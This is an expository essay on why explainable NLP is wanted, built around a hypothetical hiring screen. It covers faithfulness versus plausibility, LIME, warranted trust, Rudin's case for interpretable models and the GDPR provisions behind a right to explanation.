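# Trust and the Right to Explanation as Reasons for Explainable NLP, and What They Require of Explanations

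## Explanations in language systems and the two reasons for wanting them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with systems that process or produce human language. These systems translate documents, sort product reviews, grade essays and answer questions. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of the field, describes their use in healthcare, finance and customer relationship management. Most NLP systems today are neural networks, programs that turn words into numbers and process them using millions or billions of adjustable weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and engineers cannot tell from them why a particular text led to a particular output, so researchers call such systems "black boxes".

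Explainable NLP aims to provide reasons for a language system's outputs. An explanation is anything that the system, or a method added to it, presents as the reason for an output. Researchers usually give two reasons for wanting explanations: they make people trust the system, and the law gives people a right to them. Practitioners often want them for both reasons. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), the most common motive was to justify a model's outputs in order to build trust and comply with legislation.

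### A rejected job application

A company might use a language model to screen four hundred applications for an accounting post. One applicant writes that she is returning to the profession after a two-year career gap. The model outputs a rejection, and the recruiter sees her letter with the words "career gap" highlighted in red.

The applicant is invented, but employers do use language systems to screen résumés. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) presents a screening pipeline built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and reports that it takes up to 51% less time per résumé than OpenAI's GPT models. Hiring tools have also marked applicants down for bad reasons. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) recounts that Amazon trained a hiring tool, since discontinued, on past hiring data from male-dominated roles, and that the tool marked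 down résumés containing the word "women". An employer also cannot infer one model's behaviour from another's. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, and found that the direction and size of racial bias depended on the model, when it was trained and the wording of the prompt.

Word highlighting, or feature attribution, is the most familiar form of explanation in NLP. It scores each word by its influence on the output and colours the words with the highest scores. In the example, "career gap" might score 0.30 towards rejection and "chartered" 0.10 against it.

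A free-text explanation gives the reason in ordinary sentences, such as "The applicant has been away from the profession for two years and may not know the current reporting rules." Developers can train a separate component to write the explanation or ask the LLM that produced the decision to add one. In a variant called chain of thought, the LLM writes intermediate steps before giving its answer. Because the steps come first, readers easily assume that they show how the LLM reached the answer. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) caution in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether the answers follow from the displayed reasoning.

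A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "Without a gap in the last five years, the outcome would have been an invitation." This comes closest to what the applicant wants to know. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) observe that the builders of a system ask whether it works as intended, while the people it makes decisions about ask whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time. If the system only highlights two words in red, the applicant can't tell whether a shorter gap, a different phrase, or a sentence explaining the gap would have helped.

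Highlighting of this sort is usually post-hoc, meaning that a method produces it after the output and doesn't show how the model works inside. The alternative is transparency, which means that a person can understand the model's workings directly, as with a ten-line checklist that deducts two points for any gap longer than a year. Developers sometimes claim that neural networks are partly transparent too. Attention weights, internal numbers that govern how much the network draws on each word, were long treated as a built-in explanation, until several studies cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other.

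### What it means for an explanation to be faithful and for trust to be warranted

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and much of the later debate relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the model actually marked the applicant down for her postcode, and deleting "career gap" from the letter would have changed nothing. The red highlighting is then plausible, because recruiters expect gaps to count, but unfaithful. Highlighting the postcode would have been faithful, even if it looked odd.

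An explanation can be faithful whether or not the reason it gives is a good one. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of the model's decision process from a correct argument for solving the task. If the model did reject the applicant for her career gap, the highlighting is faithful even if gaps are irrelevant to accounting. Whether they are relevant is an open question. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten language models tested leaned towards agreeing that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, but the paper reports no known published study that settles whether they do once hired.

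Plausible explanations can also be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that free-text explanations that another LLM rated as more plausible also tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness, though the paper urges caution because the sample was small. But it is dangerous to treat plausibility as proof of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, since an explanation can convince people whether or not the model is right.

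An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighter that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to accept outputs whose highlighting looked sensible and make better decisions, although every highlighted word was irrelevant to the model's output.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the person and trustworthiness as a property of the system. The recruiter trusts the model if she expects it to do what it should and accepts the risk that a mistake will make the company miss out on a good accountant. If she has nothing to lose, trust is not involved. Her expectations of the model form a kind of contract. The paper calls for making this contract explicit, because a model may be trustworthy for one purpose,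 such as predicting job performance, and untrustworthy for another, such as treating men and women alike.

Trustworthiness is the model's actual capacity to keep that contract. Trust is warranted when this capacity causes it, so that the trust would fall if the capacity fell. A recruiter who trusts a model for its attractive interface has unwarranted trust, because her trust would stay the same if a random number generator replaced the model behind that interface. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness leads to misuse of the system, and too little trust leads to disuse.

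Reliance is a behavior. The recruiter relies on the model when she sends the rejection it proposes, and overrelies when that rejection is wrong. Reliance does not require trust, since a recruiter with four hundred letters to clear by Friday may follow a model she thinks is mediocre.

### The two arguments

In its usual form the argument from trust runs as follows:

1. People will not use, or should not use, a system that they do not understand.
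2. Explanations give people an understanding of the system.
3. Therefore explanations give people trust in the system.

The hurried recruiter is a counterexample to the prediction that people will not use systems they do not understand. The norm that they should not use such systems can still hold, even if everybody ignores it. Explanations give understanding only if they are faithful, because a recruiter who reads an unfaithful explanation understands something other than the model. The conclusion also needs a further step, because someone who comes to understand a bad system has good reason to trust it less. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the field partly for its loose use of the word "trust".

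The argument from law concerns the applicant:

1. Whoever makes an automated decision about a person owes that person reasons.
2. Opaque models provide no reasons.
3. Therefore systems that make such decisions must come with explanations.

Statutes and courts determine how far the duty reaches. In Europe, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The duty does not always require an explanation of the model, because the employer owes the reasons, and a recruiter who reread the letter and made her own decision could give her own. An explanation of the model is needed when its output decided the case, or influenced the decision so heavily that the recruiter's account would omit the deciding factor. That explanation must also be faithful, or the applicant receives a reason that played no part in her rejection.

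NLP papers tend to state these arguments briefly in an opening paragraph and then move on to the method. In *Towards Explainable NLP*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2018) base their case for explanations on trust. They write that it is hard to persuade people to trust a black box's predictions, and that if an essay-scoring system gives only a score, "the users can hardly be convinced of the judgment". Their system writes short comments alongside its ratings of product reviews. They assessed these comments with BLEU, which scores how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. BLEU measures how closely the comments resemble ones written by people, but not whether anyone trusts the ratings.

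Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024) argue in *SIDU-TXT* that explainable AI is needed because using language models in critical products "necessitates adherence to regulatory frameworks such as the GDPR and the forthcoming AI Act". They add that winning the trust of domain experts is "inevitable" in legal and medical uses. They tested their highlighting method on asylum cases, where it fell short of what the legal experts expected of an explanation. The paper does not discuss whether highlighted words would fulfil the legal duty.

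### LIME and the experiments behind the argument from trust

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is the best-known statement of the argument from trust, which is that users who do not trust a model or a prediction "will not use it". The paper distinguishes trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. It cites earlier work on film recommendations and other automated systems as evidence that explanations can increase acceptance. In a shorter version for an NLP conference, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that explanations help to win trust "provided the explanations are faithful and intelligible", a condition that later papers often omit.

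Their method, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), produces word highlighting for any text classifier without access to its insides. It works in five steps:

1. Represent the text as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Make many variants by deleting words at random. For the sentence "I hate this movie", the 2016 blog post *LIME* gives variants such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie".
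3. Run every variant through the classifier and record the probability that comes out.
4. Give each variant a weight according to its closeness to the original text.
5. Fit a simple linear model, a sum with one score per word, to the recorded probabilities, and show the words with their scores.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

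Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a variant z, g(z′) is the linear model's estimate from the words present in that variant, and the sum runs over all variants. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. A cap on the number of words in the linear model keeps the explanation short enough to read.

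The figures in this job application example are invented, and "career gap" is treated as a single item. The full letter gets a rejection probability of 0.80. The probability is 0.50 without "career gap", 0.90 without "chartered", and 0.60 without either. A linear model with a base of 0.60 and scores of +0.30 for "career gap" and −0.10 for "chartered" reproduces all four numbers, and "career gap" is coloured red.

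Real classifiers are rarely this simple. The model might penalize a gap only when the letter does not mention parental leave, and a single score for "career gap" cannot show that. Mittelstadt and colleagues object more generally that linear approximations miss how one variable depends on another and how the effect of a change may vary with its size. Such an approximation holds only near the case it was fitted to, and a recipient who does not know its limits may be misled. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the classifier behaves very irregularly even close to the text. As a check, they applied LIME to two types of classifier simple enough for the truly important words to be known, and it recovered more than 90% of them. This result is good evidence for simple classifiers but only indirect evidence for black boxes, where the important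 words are unknown.

The paper's main text example is a classifier that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It correctly classified 94.0% of the messages held out for testing. LIME showed that it depended heavily on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject from elsewhere. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, not far above chance. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the new pages, so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the new pages.

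To test whether explanations help people without training in machine learning pick the better of two classifiers, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with at most six words highlighted in each. A hundred people took part in each version of the experiment. Participants were good at picking the better classifier in every version, and best when LIME chose the words to highlight and an algorithm chose documents that together covered the most important words. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed.

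In a further experiment, participants saw only the worse classifier and marked words that it should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and gave the new versions to other participants, for three rounds in all. Accuracy on the outside web pages rose, and each final classifier took under eleven minutes of human work.

The only comparison of people's judgements before and after seeing explanations used photographs. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with the decisive regions marked,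 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fall in trust was large, but the group was small and every student saw the explanations second, so some of the change may come from seeing the pictures twice.

Here the explanations helped by lowering trust, as the header words had done for the newsgroup classifier. The studies suggest that explanations help people notice when a classifier doesn't deserve trust. None of them tested whether an explanation raises trust in a single classifier that does deserve it, as the argument from trust would lead readers to expect.

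The examples were also easy to judge, because everyone agrees that snow does not make a dog a wolf. Jacovi and Miller point out that an explanation produces trust of this kind only if the person understands the model's true reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning. People don't agree in the same way about "career gap" highlighted in red. A recruiter who thinks gaps are a bad sign will trust the model more after seeing the highlighting, and a colleague who thinks they are irrelevant will trust it less.

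## Conceptual arguments on whether explanations justify trust

Neither the recruiter nor her colleague has learned from the red highlighting whether the model picks good accountants. An explanation can change how much people trust a model without giving them a good reason for it. Lipton (2016) raised this problem in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He complained that researchers called models "interpretable" and promised that this would produce trust, but rarely defined "interpretable" or "trust".

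Lipton argued that the demand for explanations suggests people want something from a model that developers don't measure. Developers usually score a model by comparing its predictions with known answers. But a company that screens applicants also wants the screening to be ethical and legal, and those aims are hard to turn into a number for the model to maximise.

### Four meanings of trust

Lipton argues that if trust simply means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. If a screening model had correctly predicted the job performance of 97 out of 100 new accountants, the company could point to that record, and red highlighting would add nothing. This holds as long as future applicants resemble past ones. The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues studied also had a good record, but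 it did worse when they tried it on web pages.

Trust might also be a feeling. People may be more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no practical use. Explanations can produce this feeling, but unfaithful ones can produce it just as well. A developer who wants only to put recruiters at ease therefore has a reason to make explanations plausible, but not to make them faithful.

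Explanations are more useful when trust means confidence that the model will serve people's real aims where they use it. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police chiefs decide where to send officers. The chiefs may trust its predictions and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the data, or for its own effect when extra patrols in a neighbourhood lead to extra arrests there. He also describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively and more of them survived. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. The asthma rule would have passed a test on past records, but a doctor who saw it could have objected.

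Finally, trust can mean a willingness to hand over control. Here it matters which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose the recruiter and the model would each misjudge 40 of the 400 letters. If they misjudge the same 40, she loses nothing by letting the model decide. If the model's 40 are letters that she would have judged correctly, her supervision could prevent every one of its mistakes. She can tell these situations apart without an explanation by comparing the two sets of mistakes. An explanation becomes useful if it helps her recognise the model's mistakes as they come up.

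Lipton adds that explanations can be valuable as information. A doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper gains little from the name of one conference, because she cannot combine it with what she already knows. A diagnosis model that retrieves similar past cases gives a doctor information she can use, even if those cases don't show how the model works internally.

### Transparency and linear models

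Researchers often recommend linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, as easier to understand than neural networks. Lipton replies that this depends on what "understand" means, and distinguishes three levels of transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. (NLP papers also use "simulatability" for the prediction test, in which a person only has to guess the output.) A linear model that assigns a weight to each of 50,000 words can fail this standard. A person could add up the weights for one letter with 250 different words, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. Lipton makes a similar distinction for decision trees, which lead from one yes-or-no question to the next. The path to any single answer may be short even when the whole tree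 is enormous. He concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, meaning every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. Linear models meet this requirement less well than they seem to. Each weight appears to express how strongly one feature counts, but it depends on which other features the developer included. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be associated with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features for being old, being very young or having a weak immune system. A weight of −2 for "career gap" could likewise change sign if the developer added the applicant's age.

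Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Lipton therefore fully accepts the usual claim that linear models are more transparent at this level. He qualifies it at the other two levels because linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform well, and these mean little to a reader, whereas neural networks can work on raw inputs such as words. He also notes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency.

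### Explanations that placate

People explain their own decisions post hoc, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. Lipton sees value in post-hoc explanations of models because they let developers keep an accurate black box and still say something useful about it. But he warns against tuning these explanations to satisfy subjective demands, because developers may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

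This can happen through training. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the moves and another, trained to produce explanations like those of human players, described the strategy. This training rewards resemblance to human explanations and doesn't guarantee that the explanations match the reasons for the moves. The same thing can happen through selection. A vendor of screening software might try several highlighting methods and keep the one that draws the fewest complaints from recruiters. If the software relies on postcodes, but recruiters complain about highlighted postcodes and accept highlighted career gaps, the vendor will discard the faithful method without intending to deceive anyone.

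Lipton supports the warning with evidence about human decisions, citing journalists and social scientists who found that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) warn that explanations which agree with users' opinions lead to misplaced trust in faulty models through confirmation bias, and that even trained data scientists may misuse interpretability tools.

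Lipton therefore demands that anyone who claims interpretability first define it. A developer who claims that a model is transparent can show this directly. A developer who makes a claim about a post-hoc explanation should state the explanation's purpose and provide evidence that it achieves that purpose. Liu, Yin and Wang fail this standard, because their BLEU scores do not show whether the comments convince anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues come closer, because they named a task and watched people do it.

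His scepticism also applies to transparency. Doctors might trust a simple model sooner, but patients may be better off with a more accurate one. He advises developers to check that they are not just giving in to an institution's prejudice against new methods before they give up accuracy.

### A definition of warranted trust

Lipton listed several possible definitions of trust without choosing one. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg defined trust in terms of a contract the model is expected to keep. In their account, this trust is warranted only if it would change with the model's ability to keep that contract.

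Suppose the contract is that postcodes do not affect the outcome. The screening model violates it, but the highlighter marks "career gap" in red and not the postcode, so the recruiter trusts the model to satisfy the contract. Engineers then retrain the model without postcodes. The highlighting looks the same, so her trust does not change. It was unwarranted before the retraining and is still unwarranted afterwards, because it never depended on the model's capacity to satisfy the contract. A faithful highlighter would have marked the postcode in red, and she would have distrusted the model until it was repaired and then come to trust it.

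Sociologists usually judge trust between people by the outcome, so trust was justified if nobody betrayed it. By that standard, the recruiter's trust in the repaired model would be justified. Jacovi and colleagues prefer a causal standard for AI, arguing that a model has no intentions and its capabilities are well defined. The causal standard also excludes trust that is only a feeling of ease, which can persist however badly the model performs. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) cites their work for the view that trust should rest on trustworthiness.

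The definition is generous as it stands. Almost any trust would collapse if the model began to reject every applicant, so almost any trust responds to the model's capacity a little. The degree of response is more informative, and Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment to measure it:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for instance by damaging it or by replacing it with a system that is always right.
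3. Measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

They acknowledge that such methods are underdeveloped, and they insist that people in these experiments must have something to lose. If a task is trivial, asking people whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. The students who judged the husky classifier risked nothing if it failed, so by this standard they expressed an opinion about it rather than trust or distrust.

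Trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. Intrinsic trust is based on the model's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respected studies. Extrinsic trust is based on the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanations support intrinsic trust, but a recruiter with no view on whether career gaps matter gains no such trust from learning that the model takes them into account, however simple the model is.

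The paper also qualifies Lipton's remark that accuracy alone would be enough. A model that is right on half of all yes-or-no decisions may still be right on 80% of letters from experienced applicants and 20% of letters from recent graduates. If there are equal numbers of each, a recruiter who knows this can follow the model for the first group, do the opposite for the second, and be right 80% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues use a similar case to argue that an explanation can make a model more trustworthy without improving its accuracy. But the recruiter needs to know where the model fails, and a table of accuracy by group would show this as well as an explanation of the model's reasoning would.

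On this account, explanations have three legitimate aims, each tied to a stated contract. The aims are to make a model more trustworthy, to raise trust in a model that deserves it, and to raise distrust in one that doesn't. People who argue from trust usually mention only the second aim and leave out the condition that the model must deserve the trust.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Intrinsic trust requires faithful explanations, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that nobody can guarantee these for a black box. Rudin defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the company could use the simpler model instead, so an explanation of a black box that cannot be replaced this way must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the black box in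 90% of cases, a recruiter who cannot tell which letters are in the other 10% has no reason to rely on it for the letter in front of her.

Even if the two models agreed on every result, they might use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two factors could look as if it used race. She argues only that ProPublica's model could not establish whether COMPAS uses race.

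Her remedy is to use models that people can understand directly. An algorithm called CORELS produced a complete replacement for COMPAS that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

In all other cases it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

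Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful features. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and her team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. She also conjectures a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. With a limited amount of data, many different models usually have nearly equal accuracy, and she calls these models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand, though finding it can still take a lot of computation and expertise.

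She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would require the company in the hiring example to try a short checklist before buying a neural network.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. The counterfactual explanation "Without the gap, the outcome would have been an invitation" makes a claim about only one letter, and the company can check it by running the edited letter through the model. Rudin also objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that a black box makes it hard to take account of circumstances outside the database. These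 objections limit how useful counterfactual explanations are, but don't make them false.

An approximation can also be useful despite its errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare post-hoc approximations to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know these limits. The recruiter does not know where her highlighter fails. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that even an accurate explanation of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy.

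Rudin's case is weakest for language. Her examples of accurate simple models mostly use tabular data, such as age and previous offences. A short list of word rules would miss the career gap in a cover letter that says "I left my job to care for my father". Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that transparent models have not matched the best black boxes on many high-impact applications. Rudin replies to a similar objection about images with a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and performs about as well as the black box it came from. For letters, a company could apply a transparent checklist to the qualifications and years of experience that a language model extracts, but the extraction would still be opaque.

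Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen draw much the same distinction between interpretable and explainable AI in health care, but they don't share her view of accuracy. In the passage quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they write that the black box remains the basis of the decision because it is typically the most accurate option.

One drawback of transparency is that people may game a model they understand. Lipton describes borrowers who improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no more able to repay. Rudin answers that a score people can game this way was badly designed. For example, a job applicant who knows that a checklist deducts points for employment gaps can stretch the dates of her last job. If the checklist instead gave points for a recent accounting qualification, she could raise her score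 only by earning one.

### Trust based on tested performance

Others doubt that people need to understand a model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, if doctors may rely on a treatment because it has passed rigorous trials, they may rely on a model for the same reason. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler to understand would then lead to avoidable deaths.

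Shen turns this into a general argument about trust. He adopts the idea of a contract and asks how likely a model is to keep it, given the evidence B about its behaviour:

P(the model keeps the contract | B)

The evidence consists of what he calls behaviour certificates, each of which pairs an observation with a conclusion. To test for a penalty on career gaps, the company could take 500 letters, add a sentence about a two-year gap to each, and run both versions. If rejections rise from 200 to 320, it can conclude that the model penalises gaps. How much evidence a person can collect depends on their access to the model:

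| Level | What the person can do | Possible case in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | An applicant whom nobody has told |
| 1 | Knows of the model and can run it to a limited extent | An applicant who can try a few letters on a demonstration page |
| 2 | Can run it at will, without seeing inside | An employer whose vendor sets no limits |
| 3 | Can run it and understand its insides | Anyone, if the model is a ten-line checklist |

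Shen argues that level 2, where a person can run the model on any data and any task, is sufficient to evaluate trust because that person can test any contract. Interpretability is therefore not necessary, and for complex models it is also not sufficient on its own. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test longer ones, and some programs behave in ways that nobody can determine without running them.

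Testing and explaining are less distinct than this suggests. LIME also runs variants of a text through the model and records the results, and it needs only level 2 access. Its highlighting summarises a series of small tests on one letter. This summary can misrepresent the tests, a problem Shen's approach avoids by reporting the observations along with the conclusion.

Shen's proof that level 2 suffices assumes that the tester has the right data and knows what to test for. He acknowledges that this is often not so, and that people then have to infer how the model will behave from data that only resemble the real cases. Rudin recounts how a neural network for reading X-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Testing on more images from the same hospitals might not have exposed this. Rudin opposes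 post-hoc explanations but concedes that even one of those would have revealed the problem.

In hiring, the necessary data may not exist. The company learns how well an accountant performs only if it hires her, so it cannot check whether the people it rejected would have done well. It can test whether the model penalises gaps, but not whether the penalty is a mistake. The contract may be just as hard to specify. Someone may sense that a model is unfair and work out only later which definition of fairness it violates. Shen grants that interpretability helps in both situations, because a person who understands the model can foresee failures with little or no data.

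He finds it most useful for discovering faults. If a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, it will probably fail on pictures without spoons. One bad reason can show that a model is unreliable, but dozens of good reasons do not prove that it will perform well. This would account for why explanations in the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues helped people most clearly when they exposed a fault, such as a model's reliance on the snow behind the wolves.

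The asthma case tests both positions. The pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, but using it to decide who should receive that care would have been dangerous. A hospital that used models only for the exact task it had tested them on would have avoided the mistake. But someone has to notice that predicting deaths and allocating care are different tasks, and a visible rule linking asthma to lower risk makes this easier to notice. A visible rule can also mislead if it looks sensible and doctors mistake a correlation for a cause.

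In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply to the argument from tested performance and to the charge that a preference for interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers have to take this into account. An accurate system does not help patients if doctors refuse to use it. This gives designers a practical reason to offer interpretability, but a preference among doctors does not make their trust warranted. The argument is also weaker in hiring, where a busy recruiter may use a model that she neither understands nor thinks highly of.

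*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still improve users' practical understanding of the system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test the first two benefits. The third depends on the explanation being faithful to the model in a way that the others may not. For example, if random highlighting happened to flag a hiring model's mistakes, it could improve a recruiter's decisions, but she could not honestly cite it to an applicant as the reason for a rejection.

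Blackman's 2025 systematized review of the arguments for and against requiring explainability in medicine found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explainability. In hiring, this would count more against a model that sends out rejections by itself than against one that suggests which application letters to read first. The difference between the two depends on what the recruiter does. If she has too many letters to read and approves every proposed rejection without checking it, the model is making the decisions, even though the rejections go out under her name.

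## What the law requires an explanation to contain

In European data protection law, too, the applicant's rights depend partly on whether the recruiter or anyone else at the company really considered her letter. The strictest rules apply when a machine decides alone. These rules are in the GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It gives rights to the "data subject", the person the data describe, and places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the hiring example, the applicant is the data subject and the company is the controller.

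### The provisions of the GDPR

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. A controller may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

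A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) also bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. This restriction matters for systems that read free text, because an applicant who writes that an illness caused her career gap has supplied health data, even if nobody asked for it.

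The text of Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Three other articles require the controller to provide information about automated decisions, and they share the same wording. The controller must disclose that it makes such decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the envisaged consequences for the person. The articles differ in when the duty arises:

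- Under Article 13(2)(f), a controller that collects data from the person must inform her when it collects them. For the company, this is when she submits her letter.
- Under Article 14(2)(g), a controller that obtains data elsewhere, for example from a networking site, must inform her afterwards, within a month at the latest.
- Under Article 15(1)(h), the controller must provide the information when she asks for it. She can ask at any time, including after a rejection.

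The word "explanation" does appear in Recital 71, which repeats the three safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It also gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of the decisions it covers. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves.

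### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. They derived it from the safeguards in Article 22 and the "meaningful information" required by Articles 13 and 14. The regulation allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and applies to companies outside Europe that process EU residents' data.

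Goodman and Flaxman wrote that an adequate explanation would, at a minimum, show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that a person could find out which features count most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. Following the scholar Jenna Burrell, they identified three obstacles. Companies may keep their methods secret, most people cannot read code, and the mathematics of machine learning does not match the way people reason. The duty to inform partly addresses the first obstacle, and Article 12, which requires concise and intelligible language, addresses the second. Goodman and Flaxman left the third to computer scientists and wondered what hope there was of explaining the weights of a neural network.

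One of their examples shows why a list of important features may not be enough. Suppose that white and non-white borrowers each have a 95% chance of repaying a loan. A cautious lender estimates this chance for each group and approves a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 90%. In simulations with 500 people, whenever non-white borrowers made up less than 30% of the population, the lender approved every white borrower but no non-white borrowers, because it had too few examples of non-white borrowers to be sure of its estimate. An explanation that gave only the weight of each feature could miss this, since the estimates for the two groups need not differ. A rejected borrower would also need to know the lender's approval rule.

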